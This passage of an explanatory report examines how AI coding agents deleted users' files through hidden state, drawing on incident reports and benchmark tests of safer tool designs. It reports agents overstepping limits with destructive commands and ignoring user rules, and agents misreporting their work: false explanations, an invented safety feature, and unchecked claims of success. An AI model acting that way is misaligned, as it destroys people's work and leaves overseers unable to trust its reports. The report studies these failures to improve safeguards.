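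The researchers first read 100 reports and defined labels for causes and consequences. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions. They classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The figures on consequences cover the 207 reports in the first two groups, excluding those where the answer is unknown.

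| Question | Answers, as a share of reports where the answer is known |
|---|---|
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing was wrong: 68%. Recognized the harm and apologized: 21%. Gave a false account: 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately: 83%. Later: 10%. Never: 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily: 31%. With substantial effort: 29%. Only in part: 17%. Not at all: 23% |

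An agent that gets no error message has little reason to stop, which is consistent with the 68% figure, though that figure also includes agents that did exactly what they meant to do. The 83% figure is probably too high for mishaps in general, because people can't report mishaps they haven't noticed. The 8% who never noticed are in the data only because security researchers reported those cases.

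Most of the 130 reports of a wrong action involved a wrong goal or scope, and only 27 involved incorrect use of a tool. The paper has no separate category for hidden state. It describes each report in one line, and about a dozen of these descriptions clearly involve a command that hit the wrong target because of a directory, a `~`, a link, a special name or the way a shell read the path. The descriptions often leave out the cause, so the true number is probably higher.

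The study also found 28 reports in which the harness had shortened a long conversation and dropped one of the user's instructions. The user thinks the agent still has the instruction, but it is no longer in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't solve this problem.

### Files moved to a folder that did not exist

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the agent failed to create a folder but went on as if it existed. It then tried to move Gupta's files there, and the moves overwrote all but one of them.

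Windows' `move` has the same double meaning as `mv` on Unix. Here is how that would work with three files.

| Command | If `project` is a folder | If nothing is called `project` |
|---|---|---|
| `move a.txt ..\project` | `a.txt` is in the folder | `a.txt` becomes a file called `project` |
| `move b.txt ..\project` | Both files are in the folder | `b.txt` replaces the first file |
| `move c.txt ..\project` | All three are in the folder | `c.txt` replaces the second file |

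The agent did not notice that its attempt to create the folder had failed. It could have caught the problem with a postcondition check, which tests whether a command had the intended result. Listing the new folder before the first move would have been enough.

The database entry rests on one press article, but it links to Gupta's own bug report and a transcript. The transcript is described as a PowerShell conversation, which is puzzling because PowerShell's own `move` does not replace an existing file unless the command includes `-Force`. The older Windows command shell replaces files without a confirmation prompt when it runs a script, though it normally shows one when a person types the command. The explanation therefore works only if the harness ran the moves in a way that skipped the prompt, which would be another piece of hidden state.

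A postcondition check also has to test the right thing. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, used `cp -a` to copy documents from a folder managed by Apple's iCloud service and then deleted the originals with `rm -rf`. The files on the disk were empty placeholders, which `cp -a` copied without an error, so the deletion destroyed 110 legal documents. Cowork would have caught the problem if it had checked that the copies weren't empty, not only that they existed.

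### A "~" in a list of folders

On 8 December 2025, according to Docker, a company that makes software for isolating programs, a Reddit user called LovesWorkin reported that Claude Code had wiped a Mac. A copy of the post, Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, explains that the user had asked the agent to clean up packages in an old repository. Willison (2025) quotes the command from the user's log:

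`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three names are folders in the current directory, but `~/` is the user's home directory, so the command deleted that as well. `rm` gave no warning, because it had received four valid paths.

The published explanation, that the agent "accidentally included" the `~/`, comes from Claude, which read the log afterwards. Claude referred to the agent as a separate "Claude Code instance". The log is good evidence of which command ran, but it doesn't show why the agent wrote it.

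It is at least as plausible that the repository contained a folder named `~`. A listing that marks folders with a slash would show it as `~/`, next to `tests/` and `plan/`, and an agent that copied those names into a delete command would have written exactly this one. This is a guess about LovesWorkin's case, but Zhong and colleagues list two others that began with a file or folder named `~`. The safe way to delete such a folder is `rm -rf ./~`, because the shell expands `~` only at the start of a word.

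### A shell that lost its directory

In one bug report, Claude Code was about to empty a project's `Builds/Xcode` folder when the user interrupted it. According to the summary by Zhong and colleagues, the persistent shell lost its current directory. The agent then ran `rm -rf *`, which emptied the project's top folder instead.

The interruptions in Sellen's experiment made people lose track of the editor's mode. Here the interruption seems to have changed the shell's directory, so the agent correctly remembered a directory the shell was no longer in. As far as the summary shows, no output indicated the change. If the agent had used a full path, or put a `cd` in the same command, the command would not have depended on the directory the shell was already in.

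In a similar report, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the top of a repository instead of from its build folder. The command deleted the `.git` folder, where Git keeps its history, including at least 76 commits that the user had not yet pushed to a server. In a third report, GitHub's Copilot deleted everything in the user's development folder without writing `rm`, by running the setup commands for Vite, a tool for building websites, in the wrong directory.

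An interruption can also cause damage if it comes between two steps that are harmless only when both are completed. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, a review of complaints about Codex, describes reports in which the model failed to edit a file, so it deleted the file and recreated it. If the user stops the agent after the deletion but before the file is recreated, the file is gone. The agent could avoid this by writing the new version under a temporary name and then renaming it over the old one, so a complete version always exists.

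### A temporary home directory

In July 2026, Matt Shumer posted that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new model, had accidentally deleted almost all the files on a Mac. According to the AI Incident Database, another developer, Bruno Lemos, reported a deletion three days later.

On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said these most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox to limit which files it could reach and without auto review, an automatic check for risky actions. According to Sottiaux, the model tried to point the variable `HOME` to a temporary directory, and then deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

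Redefining `HOME` can be useful because many programs keep their settings in the home directory, and a temporary one lets an agent test a program without touching the user's settings. But when the agent tries to delete the temporary directory, it can delete the user's real home directory instead. Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the command, but the shell would use the old value of `HOME` if the agent set the variable on the same line as the deletion, or in an earlier tool call with its own shell.

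If the agent had called its variable `WORK` instead, losing the value would have left it empty, and `rm -rf "$WORK"` would have deleted nothing. `HOME` is a particularly bad name to reuse because it always has a valid older value to revert to, so the shell's protections against empty variables don't help.

According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux promised to update the instructions that Codex gives the model, steer users towards safer permission settings and add safeguards to the harness. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that OpenAI then told the model not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions and added training against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files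 Without Consent* (2026) reported a fix on 20 August. The Daily News and Renascence articles are brief summaries, so their details are less certain than Sottiaux's own words in July.

The instruction about system variables addresses the cause directly, but it works only if the model follows it. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, failure to follow instructions contributed to 56 of the 290 reports. A check in the harness is more dependable because it still runs when the model does not follow the rule.

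OpenAI's explanation is stronger evidence than most because it draws on several cases that the company investigated, but the company has an interest in presenting the problem as rare and confined to risky settings. The explanation also doesn't cover everything. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* mentions that developers had also lost entire production databases, which are rarely stored in a home directory. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* points to a second cause, which more precise commands would not prevent. OpenAI had warned in the model's documentation that it could look for an alternative and take a destructive action instead of asking the user.

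### A safety test that went wrong

In *Bad news*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 to build something that would clean up after agents that kept filling `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. When Fable started a review of its own design, Anthropic's safeguards downgraded the model to Opus 5, and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside `/tmp` could lead a deletion to files stored elsewhere, so it wrote a delete script that was supposed to work only in `/tmp`. To prove that the script was safe, Opus 4.8 used it to try to delete the home directory, and the script didn't block the deletion.

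The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives a different account in *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026). It reports that the test only compared paths and correctly identified the home directory as forbidden, but that the agent then cleaned up its test files using a variable that still contained the home directory's path. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* also blames a "variable collision".

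This invented script shows how easily such a collision can happen:

```
target=/tmp/test-files
for target in /tmp "$HOME"; do
    check "$target"
done
rm -rf "$target"
```

The last line is supposed to remove the test files, but it deletes the home directory because the loop uses the same variable, which keeps its last value when the loop ends. Each line looks reasonable when read alone.

Guillemot's thread doesn't mention a variable. Campbell (2026) describes an image attached to the first post as terminal output explaining the mistake, so the story of the collision may come from the agent. In Guillemot's version, the safe delete script failed, while in the other the agent deleted the directory without using the script. Either way, the test would have been harmless if the agent had used a made-up folder instead of the real home directory.

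Tom's Hardware reports that 700 GB was lost, including a week's work. Guillemot still had many of the files on GitHub, and Codex pieced others together from fragments. The junk files in `/tmp` were not deleted.

The CyberSec Guru gives another case in which a variable held the wrong value. An agent wanted to empty a web application's cache folders. It used `find`, which searches for files and folders, to pass each cache folder to a second shell, and part of the command was:

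`sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null"`

The second shell was supposed to replace `$1` with the name of a cache folder. But the inner command was in double quotation marks, so the first shell filled in `$1`, which had no value in that shell. The second shell therefore received `rm -rf ""/*`, just as Steam's script had produced in 2015. The agent would not have seen errors about system files the account wasn't allowed to delete, because `2>/dev/null` at the end of the command discards error messages. Single quotation marks around the inner command would have left `$1` for the second shell to fill in.

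### Links to live files

A developer reported in September 2026 that an agent had deleted about 48,000 live files. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, which included rebuilding a testing environment. The environment contained junctions, Windows links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear in a second place. A deletion during the rebuild went through the junctions into the working files. It also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the developer couldn't recover the history.

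Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, identifies the agent as Claude Code. The figures in the title of another article, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, work out to more than 450 files per second, so a person who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost thousands.

The press accounts trace back to a Reddit discussion, and TechRadar writes that the agent "allegedly" deleted the files. SC Media UK attributes the accident to the agent's failure to recognize that the junctions were links. That may be right, but the agent could also have identified the links and been wrong about what the delete command would do to them. On Unix, `rm -rf` removes a link and leaves the files it points to. On Windows, whether a deletion stops at a junction depends on the program doing the deleting, so a model trained mostly on text about Unix could easily predict the wrong behaviour.

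Zhong and colleagues collected reports up to March 2026. In one, Claude Code removed some extra working copies of a project, followed junctions out of them, and permanently deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.

A full path would not have helped in either case, because the path to the test folder was correct and the problem was inside the folder. The agent could have listed the links first, or the delete tool could have required an expected file count. With an expected count of 600, the tool would have rejected the command because it matched 48,000 files.

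### Paths that changed between Windows shells

Windows has two common shells with different rules, and harnesses sometimes pass a command from one to the other. In the older command shell, `rmdir /s /q` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Zhong and colleagues list several reports in which quotation marks caused this command to delete the wrong files. In one case, it deleted more than 350 GB from a user's D: drive. In another, it emptied a whole workspace instead of one folder in it.

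The backslash makes such mistakes especially dangerous. Some programs read a backslash before a quotation mark as a sign to treat the mark as ordinary text, while others read it as part of a path. If only a single backslash of the path reaches the command shell, the command becomes `rmdir /s /q \`, which tells the shell to delete everything on the current drive. The shell can receive this command even if the agent wrote the right folder and the user approved it.

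Square brackets caused a similar accident in PowerShell, which can treat them as part of a search pattern. According to the list, an agent in the code editor Cursor tried to delete a project folder without marking the brackets as ordinary characters, and wiped an entire F: drive.

Windows reserves the name `nul` for discarding a command's output, as Unix does with `/dev/null`. Claude Code has accidentally created files called `nul` that users couldn't delete normally. In a separate report, an agent called OpenCode ran `rmdir` on `nul` and deleted every project folder on the user's K: drive.

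The cause isn't always known. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that they asked Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project directory and it began deleting files across the C: drive. The user noticed only when Codex said it lacked permission to delete some of them, and by then 700 GB was gone. Either a badly quoted path or a decision by the agent to delete far more than the user had asked could have caused this.

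### Uncommitted work in Git

At least 13 of the 290 reports describe agents that used Git to discard work. `git reset --hard` returns the working files to an earlier commit and throws away uncommitted edits, while `git clean` deletes files that Git isn't tracking.

| Command | Agent | What the user lost |
|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard origin/main` | Claude Code | Two days of work on infrastructure code |
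| `git stash drop` | Claude Code | Three days of stashed work |
| `git reset` | Codex | Six hours of changes to existing code |
| `git restore .` | Codex | Hours of uncommitted work |
| `git clean` and `git reset --hard` | Gemini CLI | 11.5 hours of design work |

Most of these commands, unlike `git checkout docs`, have a clear meaning. `git restore .` discarded the unstaged edits in the current folder, as it is designed to, but the agent may not have known that some of those edits were the user's. An agent that assumes it made every change in the folder will treat `git restore .` as a way to undo its own work.

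In other cases the agent seems to have known what its command would do. One user reported that Codex had discarded their unrelated edits to make a "clean" set of changes for review. The users who lost the stashed work and the six hours of changes had written instructions prohibiting the commands. A harness that committed the user's edits to a temporary branch before each session would have saved most of this work. Spelling out every name in the Git commands would not have helped.

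The user lost the two days' work when one of several copies of Claude Code running at once reset the main working folder. The agent may have mistaken that folder for a separate copy of the project, where a reset would have been harmless.

### Repairs that caused more damage

An agent that discovers a mistake often tries to fix it right away, based on the same misunderstanding of the machine that caused it. AInauten's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* summarizes a case in which the agent mixed up the rules for writing paths. It mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup it had created by accident, deleted the directory to undo the error, and then apologized with "Sorry, typo".

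Zhong and colleagues list several more cases. After Claude Code destroyed the `.git` folder with the 76 commits, it discarded the user's code while attempting a recovery. When another user asked Claude Code to reorganize some commits, it deleted their uncommitted files. It then restored old versions, supposedly to recover the files, and deleted everything again. Gemini CLI replaced large files with the fragments it had read, and tried to repair them with a `git checkout` that lost even more.

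Trying to restore a deleted file is risky even if every command is correct, because new files can overwrite the part of the disk that still holds the old data. An agent that gets a surprising result from a destructive command should therefore stop writing to the disk and tell the user. The harness could enforce this by limiting the agent to read-only commands until the user replies.

### Agents' explanations of their own mistakes

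Many of these stories include a confession. In Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent how this could have happened, it replied that it had broken its most basic safety rule, never to guess.

A confession like this is weak evidence about the cause. The model writes it from the prompt, like any other text, and by then the prompt includes the damage and an upset user's question. The model usually has no separate record of what it expected when it wrote the command. "I guessed" fits almost any accident, and a different copy of the model could write much the same apology after reading the same log.

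Agents sometimes give false explanations of what they did. Zhong and colleagues report that one agent discarded a user's work with `git reset --hard` and then made up a safety feature. Another broke a rule against making commits and invented a justification when the user objected.

An explanation is more useful when someone can check it. Claude's reading of the log in the `~/` case included the command, and anyone who knows the shell can confirm what that command does. The best evidence of an agent's intention is what it wrote just before running the command, such as "I'll empty the build folder", because the agent didn't yet know the outcome. Comparing that sentence with the directory where the command ran would show whether the two matched, but few public reports include both.

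### What public reports cannot measure

The number of reports depends on three things that nobody outside the companies knows:

reports = *N* × *q* × *f*

Here *N* is the number of sessions, *q* is the chance that a session includes a harmful mistake, and *f* is the share of those mistakes that somebody reports publicly. Suppose one product has 100 reports from 10 million sessions, and another has 10 reports from 100,000. If *f* is the same for both, a session with the product that has fewer reports is ten times as likely to include a harmful mistake.

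The value of *f* matters just as much. The 27 reports of incorrect tool use would imply 270 such accidents if one in ten was reported, and 270,000 if one in 10,000 was. OpenAI can estimate *N* for its own products, but Sottiaux called the deletions extremely rare without giving a figure, and the company also depends on users to notice and report what they have lost.

Near misses are almost absent from the 290 reports. In one, Copilot proposed deleting a folder when the user had asked it to move a file, and a permission prompt stopped it. Most near misses leave no record. If an agent runs `rm -rf build` in the wrong directory and there is no `build` there, the command does no harm, and neither the agent nor the user finds out. These cases matter because the agent makes the same mistake as in the harmful ones and avoids damage only by luck.

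The reports also provide no way to compare short commands with explicit ones, because nobody files a bug report when a full path prevents an accident. Harnesses handle every command, so they already have much of the missing information. A developer could record the directory in which each command ran and the files it changed, then count how often these differ from what the agent had just written that it would do. The resulting rate would include mistakes that did no harm.

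## Tests of AI agents with different tool interfaces

Researchers can give the same agent the same task with two versions of a tool to find out which design prevents accidents, something public reports can't show. Several groups published tests like this in 2026, and others added hidden state to their tasks to see how agents handle it.

### What AFT-Bench changed

AFT-Bench, Wang's set of tests, puts an agent in a small simulated world and causes a fault at a chosen moment. For example, it drops a server's reply just after the server has carried out the request. Wang ran six sets of tasks with three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) and collected 2,385 results. AFT-Bench scored each run on the final state of the simulated world, regardless of what the agent claimed in its closing message. A refusal counted as correct if the task's rules called for one.

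| Situation | What the stronger interface adds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a long list of tools | Short descriptions, with full details on request | 4,013 fewer tokens of tool descriptions on average |
| Something interrupts an operation | A way to resume the same operation | Recovery up 100 points |
| The program running the operation loses its memory | A lasting record of the operation | Recovery up 100 points |
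| The reply gets lost after the server has acted | Protection against carrying out the same request twice | Duplicate effects down 56.9 points |
| Data or permissions change before the agent acts | Conditions that the service checks before making a change | Unsafe changes down 50.0 points |
| The service reports the wrong outcome | A way to check the actual outcome | Wrong final claims down 27.8 points |

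The points are percentage points. In a seventh comparison, agents with the short descriptions found the right tool in lists of up to 1,000 tools about as often as agents that saw everything.

The protection against duplicates works like an idempotency key, and the conditions on changes are expected-state arguments. The estimates for both are imprecise. With 72 pairs of runs for each, the 95% confidence intervals are 37 to 76 points for duplicates and 31 to 68 for unsafe changes. Wang also repeated these two tests using a real database, SQLite, instead of the simulation. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe changes, and the stronger ones produced none.

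### Gains that depend on the model

The two 100-point gains follow almost by construction, because Wang removed the feature for resuming an interrupted operation and then measured whether agents could resume it. All three models always resumed it with the feature and never without it. This confirms that agents use the feature when they have it, but no model, however capable, could have recovered without it.

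The drop in duplicates is also partly a result of the design, because the service ignores repeated requests whatever the model does. The number of duplicates this prevents depends on how often the agent would have repeated a request, and the benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models.

The effect of checking the outcome depended most on the model. Checking reduced wrong final claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already worded its reports cautiously enough to avoid these errors. The pooled figure of 27.8 is the average of these three results and does not describe any one model well. In a separate test, where the service finished only part of a job but reported finishing more, checking raised the share of correct final claims by 51.9 points, though this is based on only 27 pairs.

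All of these figures come from runs in which Wang deliberately caused a fault. If a real service lost one reply in 10,000, it would lose 100 replies in a million requests, and a reduction of 56.9 percentage points would prevent about 57 duplicates. Preventing those duplicates would matter a lot for payments but very little for searches.

### Checking before trying again

Mansoor and colleagues tested their wrapper, which checks whether an action has already taken effect before repeating it. They used one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two office tasks in a simulator. In the customer task, the agent had to create a customer record, mark the customer as active and send exactly one welcome message. In the invoice task, it had to update an invoice, create a matching record and mark that record as complete.

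The simulator caused four kinds of fault: lost replies, changes that took time to become visible, operations that only partly finished, and conflicts with someone else's change. It lost 5% of replies at the low setting and 35% at the high setting. Each figure in the table comes from 25 runs, for a total of 300 runs.

| Task | Faults | Runs with duplicates: plain retry | Runs with duplicates: wrapper | Success: plain retry | Success: wrapper |
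|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

The comparison favors the wrapper because the plain agent was instructed to retry without checking. Left to its own judgement, it might have checked some of the time. The drop in duplicates also narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold for the customer task at low and medium fault levels, although the paper's summary describes it as significant in every setting.

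With plain retries, the invoice task succeeded in 96% of runs at the high setting, but 76% of runs contained a duplicate, so success rates alone would have missed much of the problem. The wrapper didn't eliminate duplicates. One likely reason is that some lookups ran before a completed change was visible.

In a separate run of the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues tried a version that checked but never retried. It succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for plain retries. The difference between 80% and 72% could well be chance, but it fits their explanation that every retry is another opportunity for something to go wrong.

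### When the agent could check but doesn't

Unlike the wrapper, which checks automatically, *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the checking to the agent. Half of its 24 tasks require the agent to change something, for example by booking a train, refunding a customer or submitting a code change. In some runs of these tasks, the agent's first request to make such a change gets a reply like "pending", with a note that the result isn't confirmed yet. The reply is identical whether or not the request has taken effect.

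This resembles the lost reply in AFT-Bench, except that every task includes a safe way to find out what happened, such as listing the traveller's bookings. An agent that checks first can choose correctly in either case, so the interface isn't operationally ambiguous in Wang's sense.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Reply to the first request | What happened to the request | Runs that reached the goal |
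|---|---|---|
| Clear | It took effect | 70 of 180 |
| Unclear | It took effect | 67 of 180 |
| Unclear | It had no effect | 14 of 180 |

The agents received the unclear reply in 310 runs. In 63 of these, the agent looked up the state before repeating the request. In 12, it repeated the request first, and in the other 235, it did neither. In most of those 235, the agent ended by submitting its work as if the request had gone through.

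The 67 successes in the middle row therefore depended heavily on luck. In 52 of them, the agent neither checked nor repeated a request that happened to have worked. The same behaviour failed in all 116 runs where the request hadn't worked. In a test where requests always take effect, this behaviour would have earned full marks.

The models were small enough to run on a single workstation or graphics card, so leading models may do better. Still, the two best completed 22 of the 24 tasks under ordinary conditions but only about half of their runs when a reply was unclear. Some agents may also have taken "pending" to mean that the request would finish by itself, as often happens with real services. Zhu and colleagues chose the analysis of follow-up behaviour after seeing the results, so it is better suited to suggesting an explanation than to confirming one.

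Agents can also fail to check a program's state at the start of a task. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often act as if a program is in its default or empty state, which the paper calls "clean-slate" bias. In its example, a shopping cart already contains a banana. The agent adds the item the user wants and checks out, which also buys the banana because the checkout command buys everything in the cart. A command that named the items to buy, or that failed if the cart held anything else, would have prevented the mistake.

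The best model in that study, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55% of the 47 tasks. Three volunteers who used the same tools by typing commands completed 94%. The model and the volunteers both made about ten successful tool calls per task, so the volunteers' advantage didn't come from making more calls. Stronger models have appeared since, and the study compared different models rather than different tool designs.

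ToolSandbox (2024) is a benchmark for agents that use tools during a conversation. According to Wang, its tasks contain implicit state dependencies, meaning that whether a call works can depend on facts the request doesn't mention. The benchmark scores intermediate steps as well as the final result. Benchmarks like this can show that agents have difficulty with hidden state, but not which interface would make it easier.

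### Routine commands that do hidden damage

An agent has no reason to check for damage it doesn't suspect. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 accident reports, built 11 small projects in which a routine command also does something destructive. For example, a program that should only format code deletes documentation, and one that should only check for mistakes deletes source files. Using a full path would not help, because the destructive behavior is hidden inside the program.

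They gave the tasks to four coding agents in their normal form.

- Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program, which means translating it back into readable code, and asked the user before going on.
- Copilot also let the damage happen in ten tasks. In the other, it read the scripts first and asked.
- Gemini CLI let it happen in nine tasks and failed to run the command in two.
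- Codex ran into the limits of its sandbox every time and asked for permission to run the command outside it.

Zhong and colleagues did not count Codex's questions as successes. The questions showed the command but not the damage it would do, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

The researchers then ran Claude Code again, with the same model, on YoloFS, a file system they designed for agents. After each command, the agent saw a list of the files that the command had created, changed or deleted, and could restore them to an earlier state. Nobody told it to look for damage, but it undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks.

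| Where the destructive step was | Tasks | Damage undone by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| In one readable script | 3 | 2 |
| In a script that a build file starts | 3 | 2 |
| Behind a chain of three or more files | 2 | 2 |
| In a compiled program without source code | 3 | 2 |

The agent did as well with compiled programs as with readable scripts, presumably because it judged the commands by their effects. When the mistake-finding program deleted two files, the agent reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool and went back.

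In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for normal deployment. An installation script replaced the project's settings with standard ones, which the agent considered "safe and expected for a dependency installation". A program that was supposed to repair settings reset two files, and the agent took the changes for the repairs. In all three cases, the agent saw every change but did not know what the user wanted to keep, and a longer list of changes would not have included that information.

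YoloFS gave the agent both information and a way to undo changes, so the test can't show how much each contributed. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. Two deleted files stand out in a list of three changes but would be easy to miss among the thousands that a large build can produce.

On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS's protection (99%) as without it (98%). It needed the user's permission 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, because YoloFS prompts the user about access to files outside the project rather than about each command.

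### Staging, snapshots and remote services

When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stages the change in a separate store and leaves the original alone. The agent still sees the file as changed or deleted, so its next command works normally. At the end, the user reviews the changes and accepts or discards them, which the agent can't do itself. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command. If the agent writes `notes.txt` and then runs a program that deletes two files, it can go back one step to restore the two files and keep the notes. It can also reverse the rollback later, because YoloFS keeps the abandoned state.

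Staging can't undo a payment or unsend an email, and it can't make an agent forget a password it has read. YoloFS therefore has to request permission before the agent reads sensitive files.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes snapshots that cover running programs and changes to a remote database as well as files. A proxy passes requests between the agent and the database, and saves the contents of each row before the agent changes it. To undo the changes, the proxy restores the saved contents in reverse order. It rejects requests that it could not reverse.

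Unlike a staged change, a change to the remote database takes effect immediately. A colleague might read or act on it before the agent undoes it. The design also depends on nobody else changing the same data, since restoring an old row could erase their work.

Rolling the machine back can itself create hidden state, because the agent's prompt still describes files and records that no longer exist. Planarian therefore gives the harness a description of the restored state to add to the prompt, along with a record of what happened on earlier attempts, so the agent keeps what it learned from a failed attempt after its effects are undone.

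Planarian's snapshots added 1% to 3% to the time that tasks took in tests on system administration, software builds and databases. Guo and colleagues also tested it in video games. When agents could return to an earlier point, scores rose fifteenfold in a Mario game and by 40% in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Some of this gain may have another cause, because scores also rose when Planarian took snapshots that the agent couldn't use.

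A lost game is also hard to overlook, so these results show that agents can use an undo feature well after an obvious failure. The YoloFS tests show that agents often recognise damage nobody has pointed out. Guo and colleagues did not test whether agents recognise such damage, or compare their system with YoloFS.

### Defaults that agents have to invent

Explicit commands also have a drawback, because somebody has to supply every detail. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of agent on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. One kind used the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would, and the other used only the command-line tools from the *CLI-Anything* project.

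One task was to add a sphere to a drawing in FreeCAD, a design program, and label it "Planet". FreeCAD gives each object an internal name as well as a label. When someone adds a sphere through the menus, FreeCAD sets the internal name to `Sphere`, and the user changes only the label. The command-line agent produced a sphere whose internal name was `Planet`. The checking program looked for an object with the internal name `Sphere`, didn't find one, and marked the task as failed.

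In another task, the agent had to change the default sample format in Audacity, a sound editor. Its tools had no command for that, so it chose a plausible setting, `DefaultProjectSampleFormatChoice`. Audacity stores the format under another name, as the number 524293, and that setting did not change.

Zhou and colleagues don't give a separate figure for wrong defaults, but they examined 80 failed runs by the best command-line agent and attributed 75 of them (93.8%) to missing or faulty commands. A wrong default was therefore the main cause of at most five failures. They counted cases like the Audacity one as missing commands, so agents may have invented values of some kind more often than that.

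The missing commands also explain much of the difference in success. The best screen-based agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. After the researchers repaired the command-line tools, the same agent completed 69.3%. They used the checking program's requirements to decide what to repair, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what a developer could expect on new tasks.

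A tool can require a complete command without making the agent invent any part of it. If the tool has a command that prints the name FreeCAD would assign, the agent can copy that name. If the name follows a fixed rule, the tool can apply the rule itself and report the resulting name.

### Self-contained requests

Many agents reach remote tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A revision of 28 July 2026 made its core stateless, which applies explicit invocation to the connection between an agent and a server. Wang explains that each request is now self-contained, so a server no longer has to rely on earlier messages in a session to interpret it.

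The revision also comes with an extension for long-running jobs. The server gives the agent a handle, which identifies the job and lets the agent check its status, update it or cancel it. This provides roughly what Wang removed in the two tests with 100-point gains. The harness should store the handle, like an idempotency key, somewhere safer than the conversation.

Wang points out that the protocol leaves many decisions to whoever builds the tool. It doesn't specify whether repeating a request repeats its effect, when a retry is safe, whether a server should reject a change based on old data, or what evidence is enough to show that a job succeeded. A stateless protocol can also connect an agent to a stateful service, where a self-contained request to check out still buys whatever is in the cart.

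### Explicit commands, visible effects and guessing

The strongest support for explicit invocation in these tests is the 50-point drop in unsafe changes in AFT-Bench, because the stronger interface let a change depend on a stated condition. The drop in duplicates also supports it, since the service has to be able to recognise a repeated request. YoloFS, the wrapper and Wang's test of final claims support a different remedy, showing what a command did after it has run. The two remedies address different failures. A stated condition can prevent a change based on old data, but it would not have revealed that a packaging command deletes source code.

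The agents in *AGIBenchmark* could look up the state whenever they wanted, but usually didn't. YoloFS, by contrast, showed the agent the changes after every command, and the wrapper checked automatically. Automatic reporting seems the safer choice, though the studies used different models and tasks, so they don't prove that it works better.

These tests mostly concern the condition of objects and the history of earlier commands. None of them varied the current directory, a shell variable or a configuration file while keeping everything else the same. Anthropic's short account of its own coding agent is still the most direct evidence about full paths.

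None of these papers reports a test of DWIM against explicit invocation. Researchers could run such a test by giving one model the same tasks in an ordinary shell, a shell that guesses which folder the model means, and a shell that rejects relative paths. They would count wrong targets, unfinished tasks and extra steps.

If one command in 1,000 hits the wrong target in the guessing shell and one in 10,000 does in the strict shell, a test would need roughly 10,000 commands in each shell, or about 35 sessions of 300 commands, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if errors clustered. Planting two folders called `build` in every task would reduce the number needed, but the test would no longer measure how often the mistake happens in ordinary work.
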